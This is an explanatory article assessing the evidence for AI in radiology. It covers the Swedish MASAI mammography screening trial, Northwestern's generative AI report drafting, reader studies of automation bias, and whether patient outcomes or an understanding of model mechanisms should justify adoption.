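MASAI, a Swedish trial, measured the overall effect of using AI in breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. Lund University explains that in the AI group, the software's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read the images, and the software marked suspicious areas for them.

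*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the main results. The main outcome was interval cancers, which screening does not detect and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last.

| Outcome | Screening with AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
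| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Earlier analyses found that radiologists had 44% less reading work and that 29% more cancers were detected, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

The researchers set out to show that AI did not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%. The ratio of the two groups' rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit, an 18% increase, just meets that standard. The interval also includes 1, so chance could easily explain the difference. The trial therefore did not establish a reduction, although news reports such as ecancer's announced a 12% reduction in later diagnoses.

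The gain in sensitivity, the share of all cancers (including interval cancers) that screening detected, is statistically significant. Based on the published rates, screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, while interval cancers numbered about 82 and 93. The AI group therefore had roughly 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have harmed the woman, and counts of interval cancers can't distinguish between these cases.

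### What the trial settles and what it leaves open

These results do not depend on knowing which image features the software used. If it missed cancers because it relied on a shortcut, the counts already include them, along with any that radiologists missed because they trusted the software. Laboratory tests lack this advantage because they examine the model without the people who use it. Random assignment also makes differences between the two groups of women an unlikely explanation for the results.

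The trial compared two complete workflows, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the marks on the images and how much came from giving high-risk mammograms a second reader.

A trial's average result may not hold at other hospitals. In a hypothetical example, radiologists find 75% of cancers without AI, and AI raises this to 85% on images from scanner A but lowers it to 65% on images from scanner B. A trial in which 90% of cancers were imaged on scanner A would measure a sensitivity of 83% with AI, up from 75%. At a hospital where only 30% of cancers were imaged on scanner A, the same software would lower sensitivity to 71%. Gommers and colleagues report a gain that was consistent across age and breast density, which is reassuring about those two features but doesn't show that the gain would hold across scanners.

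Software also changes faster than trial results can be published. MASAI's last participants joined in December 2022, and its main results appeared more than three years later, when a hospital might well be buying a newer version. At that point, MASAI was the only randomised trial of AI in mammography screening with results, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

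### Draft reports in twelve hospitals

The evidence on report generators is at an earlier stage. In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues studied a model in everyday use at Northwestern's 12 hospitals in 2023 and 2024. The model drafts a report from the X-ray, an earlier X-ray, the reason for the examination and the radiologist's name, which may let it imitate that person's style. The radiologist then edits the draft.

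The team compared 11,980 X-rays reported using the model's drafts with an equal number that the same radiologists had reported before they began using the model. Average reporting time fell from 189 seconds to 160, though the true saving could be anywhere from about 8 to 51 seconds. Reporting times didn't change among radiologists who didn't use the model, so a general speed-up is an unlikely explanation. But radiologists could choose when to use a draft, and they may have chosen easier films. Carey's *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time* describes a follow-up of 52,230 CT studies at the same institution, which found that reporting efficiency rose by nearly a quarter.

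Other radiologists scored 800 finished reports for quality without knowing which had started as drafts, and found no significant difference in clinical accuracy or wording. Radiologists later corrected 17 of the assisted reports and 16 of the others.

Both checks could miss rare but serious errors. If one in 200 assisted reports retained a dangerous mistake from the draft, the 400 assisted reports in the review would contain about two such mistakes. Corrections are an even less sensitive check, because someone has to notice a mistake before it can be corrected.

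Huang and colleagues also tested whether the drafts could be used to identify unexpected pneumothoraces that needed urgent attention. These cases are close to the group that a model relying on chest drains would miss. The system screened 97,651 X-rays without alerting anyone and flagged 24 of the 33 such cases, or 73%. With so few cases, the true figure could be from about 56% to 85%. The radiologists' reports defined the 33 cases, so any that both the radiologist and the model overlooked would not count.

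### Do radiologists catch errors in a draft?

The Northwestern figures don't show how many mistakes the drafts contained or how many the radiologists removed. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, a 2024 pilot study, is better designed to measure this. Three radiologists edited either a standard template or a simulated AI draft. The researchers had planted one to three errors in half of the cases, so they could check whether the radiologists removed each one. Three readers are too few to estimate how often radiologists in general would leave such errors in.

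Studies of acceptance are harder to interpret. Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* describes how five radiologists read 756 chest X-rays faster with AI drafts and, over time, approved more of the drafts unchanged. The researchers interpret this as growing confidence. That confidence is good only if the approved drafts were correct, and the experiments with wrong advice give reason to check whether they were.

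AI's effect on readers' accuracy has varied between studies. Eight readers who used AI to help fill in structured reports on 35 bedside X-rays all became more accurate, and the novices gained most, according to EMJ's *AI Tools Can Improve Accuracy in Radiograph Reporting*. In other research, described in EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy*, AI saved time without improving diagnosis.

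### Outcomes or mechanism

Some researchers argue that good outcomes make it unnecessary to know how a model works. Doctors have long prescribed drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understood, because trials showed that patients did better. Gommers and colleagues take the MASAI trial as sufficient reason to consider using AI in screening, and Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam would rather rely on thorough testing than on explanations. The reader studies partly support this view, since knowing what a model based its output on helps little if clinicians follow its advice anyway.

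The opposing argument is that a drug's molecule stays the same, while a model's input can change even if the model does not. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment where 20 people scanned the same five patients with ultrasound, and the AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who held the probe. The COVID-19 model in Chicago lost accuracy on newer patients at the institution that had supplied its training images. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports that Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna warned in an editorial on the Nottingham study that radiologists used to a good system may overlook a change after a software update.

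How serious this is depends on how quickly a hospital would notice a problem. A hospital that tracked only outcomes would notice very slowly. At MASAI's rate, a programme that screens 20,000 women a year would expect about 31 interval cancers. A 20% increase would add six, which is about as much as the number varies by chance from year to year. The programme would also have to wait up to two years to count the cancers.

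Clauser recommends regularly testing the software on a separate set of images from each hospital's patients, which can reveal a drop in accuracy within days. Knowing what the model relies on would help a hospital choose the test images. If a model responds to the way one manufacturer processes images, for example, the hospital should test it again before replacing a scanner.

Patient outcomes therefore provide a good case for adopting AI in screening programmes that resemble MASAI's, but the case weakens with each change of scanner, population or software. There is no such case yet for AI-drafted reports, because the hospital studies measured reporting time and report quality, not patient outcomes.
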